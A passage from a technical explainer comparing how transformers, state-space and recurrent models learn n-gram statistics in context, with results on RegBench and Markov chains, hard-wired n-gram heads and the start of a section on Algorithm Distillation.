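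There is also less causal evidence for larger models. It consists of single-token replacements in GPT-2 Small and head removals on synthetic prompts in models of up to 3 billion parameters. For Mistral-7B, there are only attention measurements. If adding hard-wired n-gram heads improves a language model, that can show that longer matches are useful, but not that the model had learned to make them. One could measure the order of the heads in Mistral-7B by repeating the GPT-2 Small experiment there, replacing the tokens two, three and four back one at a time and recording both the attention and the predicted probabilities.

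## Compare transformers with recurrent and state-space models

N-gram heads find matches with attention, which accesses the whole prompt for every prediction. Recurrent and state-space models instead keep a state of fixed size, update it with each new token and predict from the state alone. At the end of the running example, `a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`, a recurrent model can't search the prompt for earlier occurrences of `a b`, so it needs to have stored what followed them as it processed the tokens.

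If such a model predicts badly, you can't tell from a benchmark score whether its architecture can't express the counting rule, the model didn't learn the rule from the available data, or its state is too small to hold the counts.

### Ten architectures on RegBench

Akyürek and colleagues trained ten architectures on RegBench, the benchmark of random automata. They differ mainly in how a new token changes what the model keeps:

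| What the model keeps | Models |
|---|---|
| Every earlier position, reread by attention | Transformer |
| A state with the same linear update for every token | S4 |
| A state or long convolution in which the tokens affect what goes in, but not how fast it fades | Linear Transformer, RetNet, RWKV, H3, Hyena |
| A state in which the tokens affect both | Mamba, GLA |
| A state with a non-linear update | LSTM |

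S4's fixed update makes training fast because one convolution can process the whole sequence. But it also makes the state a weighted sum of the layer's inputs. A weighted sum of single tokens can't show how often `b` followed `a`, so an earlier layer has to combine each token with the one before it.

Akyürek and colleagues trained each architecture on between 150 and 40,000 problems, with 200 or 400 passes over the data. They used validation data to choose the width, the number of layers (up to 12) and other settings, but tried only two learning rates. They scored the models by accuracy and total variation distance (TVD) and compared them with n-gram counting with back-off and Baum–Welch, two baselines that need no training problems.

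Transformers did best on both measures across a range of training set sizes. Most of the other models did worse than the baselines unless they had a very large training set, and the convolutional models did especially badly. With 2,500 problems, the transformer had an accuracy of 92.6% and a TVD of 0.203, compared with 80.0% and 0.392 for RetNet and 52.6% and 0.624 for GLA (gated linear attention).

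Theory would suggest a different ranking. Akyürek and colleagues point out that transformers with bounded precision provably can't recognise some regular languages, while LSTMs can recognise languages more complex than regular ones. But those proofs concern a single language stored in the weights, whereas RegBench tests whether a model can learn a new language from a few hundred symbols.

The architectures differed less on associative recall, an older test in which the prompt lists pairs of keys and values and the model must give the value for a repeated key. With 40 symbols and prompts of length 382, every architecture except S4 learned the task from 5,000 examples. With fewer examples, the convolutional models, the LSTM and RWKV lagged behind. Recall requires only one order-1 match and has one right answer, so a model can pass without combining several matches or matching two tokens. Akyürek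 and colleagues note that a concurrent study by Arora and colleagues found clearer differences between the architectures by using over 1,000 symbols and several queries per prompt.

Transformers became steadily more accurate with more layers, while the other models began to overfit. Overfitting is a danger here because 1,000 problems contain only about 382,000 symbols and the models train on them hundreds of times. A large model can store the training languages in its weights, which doesn't help with new ones.

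### Later results change the ranking

Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, tested six of the ten architectures again, along with a newer one called Memory Mosaics. Each cell gives accuracy and TVD:

| Model | 1,000 problems | 2,500 | 5,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 54.5%, 0.626 | 92.4%, 0.205 | 92.7%, 0.189 | 95.5%, 0.139 |
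| Mamba | 69.4%, 0.510 | 79.4%, 0.410 | 88.7%, 0.306 | 91.5%, 0.270 |
| GLA | 51.8%, 0.653 | 51.1%, 0.622 | 82.1%, 0.310 | 92.9%, 0.190 |
| RetNet | 51.3%, 0.674 | 50.5%, 0.639 | 81.5%, 0.333 | 92.6%, 0.189 |
| H3 | 51.5%, 0.651 | 58.0%, 0.570 | 70.9%, 0.474 | 87.7%, 0.254 |
| S4 | 52.1%, 0.628 | 51.7%, 0.622 | 54.5%, 0.590 | 82.5%, 0.338 |
| Memory Mosaics | 93.9%, 0.341 | 93.7%, 0.208 | 94.6%, 0.177 | 95.4%, 0.142 |

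With 1,000 training problems, Mamba is well ahead of the transformer. With 40,000, the transformer leads the recurrent models, and RetNet and GLA have overtaken Mamba. The ranking depends on training set size, so a comparison at one size can mislead.

The scores at 2,500 problems agree with the 2024 ones for the transformer and GLA, but RetNet's accuracy is 50.5%, compared with 80.0% in 2024. This is probably because several models jump from about 51% to over 80% within a narrow range of training set sizes. RetNet and GLA make this jump between 2,500 and 5,000 problems, and the transformer makes an even larger one between 1,000 and 2,500. Close to a jump, a different random seed or learning rate could change the score by 30 points, so RetNet's lead over GLA in 2024 may be very weak evidence that it is better at this task.

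Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant, does well with little data, probably because its designers built much of an induction circuit into each layer. The key at each position is a running average of recent inputs that gives older ones less weight, which resembles the packed windows of the hand-built circuits. The value draws on the input one position ahead, so the layer stores what came next together with the context before it, and training doesn't have to discover the shift by one.

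At 1,000 problems, its accuracy is near its maximum, but its TVD is 0.341. A model that copied one earlier successor instead of estimating probabilities would show the same pattern.

A transformer's score also varies with how its layers are trained and arranged. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary twelve-layer models on RegBench with models that gained layers during training and with "looped" models, which apply the same two layers six times. Both alternatives had a lower TVD on new languages. Their advantage was largest around the fourth string of a problem, and within the first string it appeared after about 15 symbols.

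### DeltaNet and the difference between recall and counting

DeltaNet is a recurrent model designed to be better at recall. Ordinary linear attention stores an association by adding the product of a value and a key to its state:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top$$

DeltaNet first retrieves what the state already holds for the key, then moves that a fraction $\eta_t$ of the way towards the new value:

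$$S_t = S_{t-1} - \eta_t\,(S_{t-1}k_t - v_t)\,k_t^\top$$

*Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang et al., 2024) introduced an efficient way to train DeltaNet on modern hardware. DeltaNet scored 100% on an in-context recall test, compared with 94.1% for a transformer, 90.4% for Mamba and 80.8% for GLA. It also did well compared with the baselines on RegBench, but the paper reports only accuracy.

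That is a problem because the delta rule suits recall better than counting. Suppose each key stands for a context such as `a b`, the keys are orthogonal and have length 1, and the value is the token that follows. In the running example, the successors are `c`, `d` and `c`. Linear attention stores their exact counts, 2 for `c` and 1 for `d`. DeltaNet with $\eta = 1$ overwrites the old value each time, so it keeps only the last `c`. With $\eta = 1/2$, it ends with 0.625 for `c` and 0.25 for `d`, or 71% and 29% after rescaling, because it gives recent successors more weight.

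To weight all occurrences equally, $\eta$ would have to be 1 at the first occurrence of a context, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third, so the model would need to track how often the context had already occurred. DeltaNet could be very accurate on RegBench even if it stored only the latest successor of each context. Its TVD would show whether it also uses earlier successors.

### How one Mamba layer counts

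Mamba did well on random Markov chains, despite its middling RegBench scores. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained it on two-symbol chains whose transition-matrix rows were drawn independently, for which add-α smoothing is the best possible prediction. A single Mamba layer came very close to that optimum, and adding more layers made little difference. A transformer needed two layers, and its loss was further from the optimum than Mamba's at every order tested.

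The core of a Mamba layer is a state matrix $H_t$ with an update and a readout:

$$H_t = a_t H_{t-1} + \tilde x_t b_t^\top, \qquad y_t = H_t c_t$$

The number $a_t$, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old state is kept. The vectors $\tilde x_t$, $b_t$ and $c_t$ each come from a short convolution, which is a weighted sum of the last $w$ token vectors with fixed weights. The convolution does much the same job as a fixed-window head, but within the layer.

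For an order-1 chain, the layer can count like this:

1. The convolution for $b_t$ picks out the previous token, and the one for $\tilde x_t$ picks out the current token.
2. Their product is a matrix with a single 1, in the place for this pair of tokens. Adding it to the state raises the count of that transition by one.
3. With $a_t = 1$, nothing fades, so the state accumulates every transition so far.
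4. The vector $c_t$ encodes the current token, and multiplying the state by it reads out the counts of what followed that token.
5. The layers around the state add $\alpha$ to each count and divide by the total.

At the end of the running example, the state holds this table:

| Previous token | then `a` | then `b` | then `c` | then `d` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `a` | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| `b` | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
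| `c` | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| `d` | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last token is `b`, so the layer reads the second row. With $\alpha = 1$, the predicted probabilities are 2/8 for `a`, 1/8 for `b`, 3/8 for `c` and 2/8 for `d`. Unlike a softmax head, this circuit keeps the raw counts.

Bondaschi and colleagues prove that a simplified Mamba layer can compute this estimator exactly for order-1 chains over any number of symbols. The trained models resembled this construction. Their $a_t$ was close to 1 at every position, the products of $b$ and $c$ for the wrong contexts went to zero, and the constant added to the counts converged to 1, the correct value for their data.

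For order $k$ the convolutions need a window of $k+1$, enough for the context and the token that followed it. The one for $c_t$ can make do with $k$. Trained models learned order-$k$ chains when the window was at least this long. To see why a shorter window fails, take order 1 with a window of 1 and compare `a b a b a b` with `a a a b b b`. Both contain three of each token and end in `b`, so a layer that simply adds up single tokens has the same state after either. But the best estimate that `b` comes next is 1/4 for the first and 3/4 for the second. (This argument assumes that $a_t$ stays at 1. If the state faded, the order of the tokens would affect it.)

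The exact proof covers only order 1, and the simplified layer probably can't handle higher orders. Without a non-linear step, the product of $b$ and $c$ can only add up separate contributions from the two context tokens, much as in soft context matching, so it can't single out exact matches of a pair. The full Mamba layer applies a ReLU after the convolution. With two symbols coded as +1 and −1, this lets the layer detect each of the four possible pairs separately, and an order-2 table then works the same way as the order-1 table.

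Two further experiments support the counting explanation. In the first, Bondaschi and colleagues trained Mamba only on chains with transition probabilities between 0 and 0.5, then tested it on chains with probabilities between 0.5 and 1. Its predictions differed from the best estimate by 0.378 at the first token, 0.098 at the 50th and 0.007 at the 100th. The initial error comes from the mismatch between the training and test chains, and it shrinks as Mamba counts more transitions.

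In the second, a special token occasionally marked the start of a new chain. The model learned to set $a_t$ to 0 at that token, which clears the table, and to 1 everywhere else.

### What the short convolution contributes

A one-layer Mamba without its convolution failed to learn the Markov task at widths of 10, 100 and 1,000. Its average loss was 0.11 to 0.16 above the optimum. On long order-1 chains over two symbols, counting only single tokens would give a loss about 0.06 above the optimum.

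Adding a second Mamba layer made up for the missing convolution, and a one-layer transformer learned the task once it had convolutions on its queries, keys and values. Olsson and colleagues got a similar result by blending each key with the one before it. Mamba's advantage with a single layer thus comes largely from the convolution.

Bondaschi and colleagues also removed the convolution from models trained on text, and Yang and colleagues compared larger models with and without it. The table gives perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

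| Model | Test text | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2, 14.5 million parameters | WikiText-103 | 30.68 | 27.55 |
| Transformer, 14.5 million | WikiText-103 | 29.28 | 28.67 |
| Mamba-2, 12 layers, 110 million | WikiText-103 | 21.46 | 21.38 |
| Mamba-2, 12 layers, 200 million | PG-19 | 14.28 | 14.16 |
| DeltaNet, 340 million | WikiText | 29.08 | 28.24 |
| GLA, 340 million | WikiText | 28.65 | 29.47 |

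In the small models, the transformer does better than Mamba-2 when neither has a convolution, but worse when both do. With 12 layers, the convolution barely helps Mamba-2, presumably because other layers can bring in the preceding tokens. GLA does slightly worse with the convolution than without it, although the two scores come from separate studies.

These gains are weak evidence of counting within the prompt, because knowing the last few tokens also helps a model use n-gram statistics stored in its weights, and perplexity can't distinguish the two effects. The gate $a_t$ also matters on text, though it isn't needed on ordinary Markov chains. Holding it fixed raised the small Mamba-2's perplexity by 17%, compared with 11% for removing the convolution, so forgetting some of what it has read evidently helps a model predict text.

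### What a fixed state can hold

A full table of counts for $S$ symbols has $S^{k+1}$ entries. With four symbols, that is 64 entries at $k = 2$ and 262,144 at $k = 8$. A transformer doesn't need this table because it keeps the prompt and searches it for the current context at each step.

Bondaschi and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for any recurrent model, whatever its depth. If the state has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each, and the predictions stay within $\varepsilon$ of the add-one estimate, then

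$$d\,p \ge 2^k (1 - 3\varepsilon)\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

The theorem concerns order-$k$ chains over two symbols whose rows are independent and uniformly distributed. The accuracy must hold for almost every chain and sequence once the sequence is long enough. A similar argument for $S$ symbols gives growth like $S^k$.

After a very long sequence, the add-one estimates are almost equal to the true probabilities. The proof relies on the fact that the next $k$ tokens could form any of the $2^k$ contexts, so the model's state must contain the probability for every one. These $2^k$ numbers are unrelated, and each must be accurate to about $\varepsilon$. If you divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\varepsilon$, recording the right bin takes about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits per context.

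For $k = 8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the formula gives about 940 bits, or 59 numbers of 16 bits. This is somewhat too high because the last step of the proof drops a term. An estimate that is off by $\varepsilon$ can fall into a neighbouring bin, which lowers the bound by up to $\log_2 3$, or 1.6 bits, per context. With this correction, the bound is about 535 bits. It still doubles each time $k$ increases by 1, reaching about 2.2 million bits at $k = 20$.

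Bondaschi and colleagues describe the bound as a limit on the hidden dimension, but $d$ counts every number in the state. Mamba's state is a matrix, so its width can grow more slowly than $2^k$ if the other side of the matrix grows too. In their experiments with one-layer models, a width of $2^k$ was enough.

The bound applies only when the prompt is long enough to estimate every row of the table accurately. With four symbols and $k = 8$, an error of 0.05 requires about 100 occurrences of each of the 65,536 contexts, or more than six million tokens. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains only 992 sequences of nine tokens, so at least 99.6% of the table's 262,144 entries are zero. A model could store that whole prompt in 2,000 bits and compute any count from it.

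A compactly stored prompt can still be hard to search. Linear attention retrieves a context by its dot product with the stored keys, and at most 128 keys of 128 numbers each can be exactly orthogonal. If the 992 contexts instead have random keys of that size, and each of the four symbols follows a quarter of them, interference between the keys adds an error of about 1.4 to each retrieved count, when the true count is usually 1 or 0. Softmax attention is less affected by this interference because exponentiating the scores makes the weak matches negligible.

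Attention uses memory that grows with the prompt, since every layer keeps a key and a value for each token. For an order-2 chain over four symbols, 64 counts can replace a prompt of any length, so a recurrent model needs far less memory for long prompts. Attention has the advantage when there are many more possible contexts than tokens in the prompt, as is usual in text.

*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) also finds advantages for both architectures. On a task that requires assembling information by position, state-space models improve at the same rate as attention with less memory. On a task that requires looking up stored information, the paper proves that state-space models need a minimum number of state dimensions, no matter how precisely each number is stored.

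### Copying and retrieval

Recurrent models face the same limit when copying a prompt. To reproduce any string of $n$ tokens over $S$ symbols, a recurrent model must be in a different state after each of the $S^n$ possible strings, which takes $n \log_2 S$ bits. An n-gram head can copy by repeatedly finding where the last $k$ tokens appear in the prompt and appending the token that followed them. This works as long as no sequence of $k$ tokens occurs twice in the string. For 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, $k = 2$ is almost always enough.

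In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that transformers are better than state-space models at copying. Limited state size can't fully explain the gap on short strings. A string of 1,000 tokens takes about 15,600 bits, which fit in fewer than 1,000 16-bit numbers, and many recurrent models have far larger states. A model also has to learn to write the tokens into its state without interference and to retrieve them in order.

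Results on real documents only partly match this pattern. Yang and colleagues tested models with 1.3 billion parameters on extracting facts from web pages. The transformer scored 66.6% and DeltaNet 49.5%, while a DeltaNet with full attention in two layers reached 71.0%. On a reading comprehension test, however, DeltaNet beat the transformer by 37.4% to 31.5%. GLA did slightly better than DeltaNet on the web pages, although it had done worse at 340 million parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the size of GLA's state, which was equal to DeltaNet's in the smaller models but twice as large in the larger ones.

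### Why Mamba can count and still do badly on RegBench

State size is unlikely to explain the low scores on RegBench. Each RegBench automaton has at most 12 states with up to four outgoing transitions each, so its strings can contain at most 192 two-symbol contexts. A single linear-attention head of width 256 can give each of these contexts its own orthogonal key, and its state holds 65,536 numbers.

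For RetNet and GLA, the amount of training data is a better explanation. Both score about 51% with 2,500 problems and almost 93% with 40,000, so they can evidently express a good rule but need more examples than a transformer to find it. The Markov experiments used much more training data. Bondaschi and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps with batches of at least 16 sequences, each from its own random chain, for a total of at least 160,000 chains. Those chains also had only two symbols, while RegBench has up to 18.

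Mamba's result is harder to explain. Santos and colleagues measured a TVD of 0.270 for Mamba with both 20,000 and 40,000 problems, while the transformer's fell from 0.150 to 0.139. More problems of the same kind may not help Mamba much. The cause could be the settings, the repeated passes over the same languages, or the architecture. Training Mamba on a new automaton for every sequence, as in the Markov experiments, would at least eliminate the repetition.

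## Add hard-wired n-gram heads to a language model

RetNet and GLA need far more training problems than a transformer to do well on RegBench. Akyürek and colleagues tried to close this gap by adding a layer with the matching built in. The layer compares the prompt's tokens directly, finds the positions that follow an earlier occurrence of the current context, and averages the hidden states there. The model then only has to learn how to use the average, because the layer already contains the copying heads and the shift by one position.

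### The layer

For a head of order $k$, the mask marks every earlier position whose $k$ preceding tokens equal the last $k$ tokens up to position $i$:

$$M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j < i \text{ and } x_{j-r-1} = x_{i-r} \text{ for } r = 0,\dots,k-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Dividing each row by its sum gives the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which are equal for all matches. The head then applies two learned matrices, one to the current hidden state and one to the average:

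$$\text{NGH}^k(h)_i = W_1 h_i + W_2 \sum_j A_{ij} h_j$$

In the running example, `a b c a b d c b a a b c a b`, the order-2 mask at position 14 marks positions 3, 6 and 12. Each gets a weight of 1/3, so the output is $W_1 h_{14} + W_2 (h_3 + h_6 + h_{12})/3$. The tokens at those positions are `c`, `d` and `c`. The average reflects their exact counts as long as each hidden state still encodes its own token.

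If nothing matches, the second term is zero, whereas a softmax head would still have to attend to some position. Contexts that would start before the prompt never match, so the layer avoids the false matches that the hand-built circuits make at the first few positions.

### Check the formula against the code

The published formula uses a different index range, comparing $x_{i-r}$ with $x_{j-r-1}$ for $r = 1$ to $k$, which leaves out the current token. At position 14 of the example, an order-2 head built this way would match `c a` followed by any token and attend only to position 6. The code in the paper's appendix starts at $r = 0$ and finds positions 3, 6 and 12, so the printed range is almost certainly an error. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (Zisman, Nikulin et al., 2024) repeats the same range, so the code is safer to work from.

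The code requires $j < i$, which excludes position $i$ even when its token followed an earlier match. At position 10 of the example, the current token is `a`, and the earlier `a`s came before `b`, `b` and the `a` at position 10 itself. An order-1 head should therefore give `a` a third of the weight, but the code counts only the two `b`s. This affects only runs of at least $k+1$ identical tokens, which are uncommon in most text.

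Anyone who copies the code will also have to fix the block that wraps the head. The block passes the whole configuration object to a function that expects the model's width.

### Costs in training and inference

A head has $2d^2$ parameters in a model of width $d$, or about 2.1 million at $d = 1{,}024$. The matching itself has none.

During training, the printed code compares every pair of positions and stores the results in a table of 8-byte integers. Each table takes 34 MB per sequence at 2,048 tokens and 8.6 GB at 32,768, and an order-3 head needs three of them. A version for long sequences would have to group positions by context instead.

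For inference in a recurrent model, Akyürek and colleagues suggest storing the contexts in a trie. A trie is a tree in which each path from the root spells out a sequence. One way to implement this is to store each context with its newest token first, so the path `b`, `a` stands for the context `a b`. Each node keeps a count of its matches and the sum of the hidden states that followed them. For every new token, the head does two things:

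1. It follows the path for the last $k$ tokens and divides the sum it finds there by the count.
2. It adds the current hidden state to the node for the $k$ tokens *before* the current one, and raises that node's count by one.

At position 14, the node for `a b` holds $h_3 + h_6 + h_{12}$ and a count of 3. Doing the lookup before the update reproduces the code's $j < i$ rule. In this arrangement, each node's parent is always the next shorter context. *NGPU-LM* (2025), which uses n-gram models for speech recognition, stores explicit links to shorter contexts for the same purpose.

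Akyürek and colleagues conclude that n-gram heads add little overhead to recurrent inference because the heads don't need to keep the whole prompt. That is true on RegBench, where a language has at most 192 two-symbol contexts. But in varied text, a large share of three-token contexts are new, and each new one needs its own vector. If nearly all were new, an order-3 head of width 1,024 would need about 200 MB after 100,000 tokens with 16-bit numbers. The model's state would then no longer have a fixed size, although the head would use half as much memory as an ordinary attention layer's keys and values.

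### Order, placement and bundle

Akyürek and colleagues insert the heads in sequence, usually one each of orders 1, 2 and 3. Several orders help because a single exact-match head can't back off to a shorter match. When the order-3 head finds nothing, the lower-order heads can still find shorter matches, and later layers can learn how much weight to give each order.

Because the heads run in sequence, the order-2 head averages states that the order-1 head has already changed. The states at positions 3, 6 and 12 each contain information the order-1 head added about what followed earlier `c`s and `d`s, so the order-2 head can get some information about the token after next. Parallel heads would not get this information, but they would make it easier to tell which order is responsible for a gain.

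On RegBench, the bundle goes after the first layer. In the language models, one bundle replaces the second layer and another replaces the second-to-last. An early bundle leaves plenty of layers to process the matches, while a late one is close to the output. But hidden states near the output may mostly encode predictions about the next token and carry less information about the token the head is meant to copy. Akyürek and colleagues don't report results for other placements, though they mention that in a transformer the n-gram heads could also sit beside the ordinary heads of an attention layer.

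The uniform average also discards the number of matches, which Zhou and colleagues found useful on variable-order chains. Adding the logarithm of that count as an extra input would take little computation and seems worth trying.

### Results on RegBench

With 2,500 training problems, the heads brought both recurrent models close to the transformer:

| Orders added | RetNet: TVD, accuracy | GLA: TVD, accuracy |
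|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392, 80.0% | 0.624, 52.6% |
| 1 | 0.310, 81.4% | 0.302, 81.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 0.229, 92.5% | 0.211, 92.9% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.217, 94.0% | 0.207, 94.6% |

The transformer without n-gram heads had a TVD of 0.203 and an accuracy of 92.6%. Adding order-2 heads raised the accuracy of both recurrent models by 11 points, while order-3 heads added less than 2 points. This fits the order-2 head that Akyürek and colleagues found in a trained transformer.

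The models compared differ in size, because each head adds parameters and another layer. But the extra capacity is unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the third head adds as many parameters as the second and helps far less.

The choice of 2,500 problems matters more. In the tests by Santos and colleagues, even without n-gram heads, RetNet and GLA reached lower TVDs than these when trained on 40,000 problems. The hard-wired heads seem to substitute for training data, so they would probably help much less with more of it. They may also help less in newer recurrent models. In *Switching Linear Attention* (2026), all the models tested on RegBench had similar accuracy at the largest training set sizes, with DeltaNet slightly behind.

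### Results on text

Akyürek and colleagues then trained language models with 340 million parameters on 7 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books, code and other text. They followed each n-gram head with a small MLP, which brings a bundle of three to $12d^2$ parameters, the same as a standard transformer layer. The table gives test perplexity:

| Base model | No n-gram heads | Two bundles of orders 1, 1, 1 | Two bundles of orders 1, 2, 3 |
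|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 16.55 | not reported | 15.86 |
| GLA | 15.65 | 15.54 | 15.24 |
| Transformer | 16.96 | not reported | 15.82 |

The version published at ICML 2024 has the same figures as the preprint, for both RegBench and text.

The transformer improved the most, by 6.7%, even though it had two fewer layers of learned attention. Since the models compared are the same size, the gain doesn't come from extra parameters.

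The GLA row is the best evidence that matching more tokens helps. Its two hybrids have the same number of heads, layers and parameters, and differ only in how many tokens the heads match. Order-1 heads lowered perplexity by 0.11, and orders 1 to 3 together lowered it by 0.41. The transformer has no such control, so we can't tell how much of its larger gain comes from orders 2 and 3.

The transformer baseline may also be weak. Even with n-gram heads, the transformer did worse than GLA without them. All the models used the same learning rate and schedule, which may have suited the transformer badly and left more room for the heads to improve it. Akyürek and colleagues give a single figure for each model, so the variation between runs is unknown. It's unclear how much the heads would add to a model with short convolutions, which already bring in the preceding tokens.

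### What a gain says about the base model

Akyürek and colleagues take the improvement as a sign that current models, particularly at this size, are not good at learning n-gram heads from text. The models may instead learn them, but slowly. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* showed that training can stall at lower-order solutions, and these language models trained for only about 14,000 steps. GPT-2 Small, a smaller model, has a head that matches at least two tokens, so 340 million parameters should be enough to learn one.

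A third explanation is that the base model already has good n-gram heads, and the hard-wired ones free its own heads for other work.

These explanations imply different results. If learning is slow, the gap should shrink with longer training, and the matching scores of the base model's heads should rise. If the hard-wired heads free up capacity, the hybrid should also do better on tokens whose context has not occurred earlier in the prompt, where the n-gram heads find no match. Final perplexity on the whole test set can't distinguish the three explanations.

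Another control would keep the layer but replace the matching positions with the same number of random earlier ones. If the model improved just as much, the improvement would not come from matching.

### What exact matching misses

The layer matches only identical tokens, so it misses the near-repetitions that Şahin and colleagues found to be common in text, such as "National" with and without a leading space. A looser rule would catch these but also produce more false matches.

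Part of this is easy to fix, because the code can compare any sequence of discrete symbols. The matching could ignore case and leading spaces while the rest of the model still sees the original tokens. Paraphrases are harder, because the two passages may have different numbers of tokens.

*Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models* (2024) combines n-gram counts from a large reference corpus with a fuzzy search of the prompt, to handle typos and rephrasings that exact lookup misses. The published version, *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025), describes a module that finds similar passages with both exact matching and a neural measure of similarity. Kim, Mantena and colleagues report next-token accuracy up to 25 percentage points higher than other interpretable models. The module is meant as a transparent alternative to a large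 language model, so the result doesn't show how much fuzzy matching would help inside one.

The hard-wired mask also ignores partial matches, whereas the trained heads that D'Angelo and colleagues studied gave them some weight when the data made them informative. An order-3 head gives no weight to a position that agrees on only two of three tokens. The order-2 head attends to that position if the two newest tokens agree. If the mismatch is in the middle, only the order-1 head attends to it, and it treats the position like any other one-token match.

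### Let the model learn the match

Golovneva, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Token Attention*, make multi-token matching easy to learn without fixing it in advance. Their layer replaces each attention score with a weighted sum of the scores around it:

$$e_{ij} = \sum_{r}\sum_{u} \theta_{r,u}\; q_{i-r} \cdot k_{j-u}$$

Each head learns its own weights $\theta$. Suppose $\theta_{r,u} = \beta$ when $u = r+1$ and 0 otherwise, and the dot product is 1 for equal tokens and 0 for different ones. The score is then $\beta$ times the number of agreeing tokens, so a single layer performs soft context matching. For order 2 in the running example, the score of position 3 is $\beta(q_{14} \cdot k_2 + q_{13} \cdot k_1) = 2\beta$, as in the two-layer circuit. In the language models, the sum covers six queries and eleven keys, enough for a match of order 5.

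A toy task shows that ordinary attention can struggle to combine even two tokens. The model had to find the one block of random letters that contained two given letters, in any order. When a four-layer transformer had to output the whole five-letter block, its error averaged 51.6%, with a standard deviation of 43 points over three runs. The new layer's error was 0.1%. The large spread suggests that a transformer can learn the task but often fails to.

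Golovneva and colleagues also trained models with 880 million parameters on 105 billion tokens of SlimPajama. Average perplexity fell 1.4%, from 11.25 to 11.09. Some heads learned diagonal weights, which favour places where a sequence of keys matches the sequence of queries. In a test that hides facts in a long text, one such head attended to the sentence about the right city.

Multi-token matching probably accounts for only a small part of the 1.4% gain. The full model also mixes the attention of neighbouring heads and normalises each head's output. Without the mixing, perplexity was between 11.23 and 11.31, about the same as the ordinary transformer's. These figures are hard to compare with the 6.7% above, since the model is larger, was trained much longer and can leave the new mechanism unused. They are still a reason not to expect a 6.7% gain at larger scales.

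The layer adds only 0.001% to the number of parameters, but it doesn't work with the optimised attention code that makes large models fast.

### Find the longest match

*ROSA-Tuning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the longest match available instead of fixing the order in advance. The paper applies this method to Qwen3-1.7B with attention restricted to the last 2,048 tokens, so the matching has to recover information from further back.

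Their module converts each hidden state into many short binary codes. For each code, it finds the longest recent sequence that has occurred before and reads the value stored just after the most recent occurrence. The codes are learned, so different tokens can match if the model gives them the same code. Tiny changes in the weights usually don't change which position matches, so the ordinary gradient is zero almost everywhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore train the queries by comparing what the module would retrieve with each bit set to 0 and to 1.

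The search uses a suffix automaton, a compact index of every substring seen so far. For a sequence of $n$ symbols, the automaton has at most $2n-1$ states, and adding each new symbol takes constant time on average. The search runs on the CPU while the GPU computes the attention.

Using the longest match can favour a different token from averaging over all matches. At the end of the running example, the longest match is `a b c a b`, which occurred at the start and was followed by `d`. A module that read the tokens directly would retrieve `d`, while an order-2 n-gram head favours `c`. *FWKV ROSA*, a small recurrent chat model, uses the simpler method of reading the tokens directly and adds the retrieved token's embedding to its input.

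Zheng and colleagues' module raised the restricted model's average score on six long-context tests from 29.41 to 57.14, close to the 59.21 that the same model scored with full attention. Much of this gain comes from one test of finding a hidden fact in a long text, where the score rose from 6.2 to 100. Without that test, the module raises the average from 34.1 to 48.6, compared with 51.1 for full attention.

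The improved model had also trained on about 37 billion more tokens, and Zheng and colleagues don't separate the effects of this training and the module. The extra training alone probably wouldn't have produced a perfect score on the hidden fact. But the experiment shows only that matching can replace most of the long-range attention that the restriction removed, not whether matching improves a model that already has full attention.

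A hard-wired n-gram head finds where the most recent tokens appeared earlier in the current prompt and retrieves what followed them. Tables of n-gram embeddings, such as DeepSeek's Engram or *Lngram* (2026), instead store vectors learned from the training data and look them up by the most recent tokens or learned symbols. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model could use both.

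## Add n-gram heads to reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent acts in an environment and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Training normally updates the agent's weights repeatedly as it gains experience. With in-context reinforcement learning, the weights stay fixed on a new task, and the agent improves because its prompt fills with its own observations, actions and rewards. When the agent returns to a familiar place, an n-gram head could find its earlier visits in the prompt and retrieve what came next.

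Zisman and colleagues tested this idea by adding the hard-wired layer from the previous section to transformers trained with Algorithm Distillation, an established method for in-context reinforcement learning. They argue that Algorithm Distillation needs large, carefully curated datasets and that training is unstable because in-context abilities can appear and then fade.

### Algorithm Distillation

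The method comes from Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. It works like this:

1. Choose many tasks of the same kind, such as rooms with the goal hidden in different places. Train a separate ordinary agent on each task and save its whole learning history, from the first clumsy episodes to the last good ones.
2. Train one transformer to predict the actions in these histories. Each training sequence has to span several episodes.
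3. Give the transformer a new task, with an empty prompt and frozen weights. Add each step it takes to the prompt, and drop the oldest steps when the prompt is full.

The training loss is ordinary next-token prediction, restricted to actions:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $o_t$ is the current observation, $a_t$ is the action the original agent took, $h_{t-1}$ is everything before step $t$, and $n$ runs over the tasks. Since the original agents get better over time, the best guess at the next action usually comes from a slightly better policy than the one in the prompt. A transformer that learns to make this guess will improve on its own earlier episodes too.

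Laskin and colleagues checked that the learning progress matters by training the same architecture on expert behaviour only. This model failed to explore or improve in most environments. The prompt also has to be long enough to show progress, and near-optimal learning needed two to four episodes of context.

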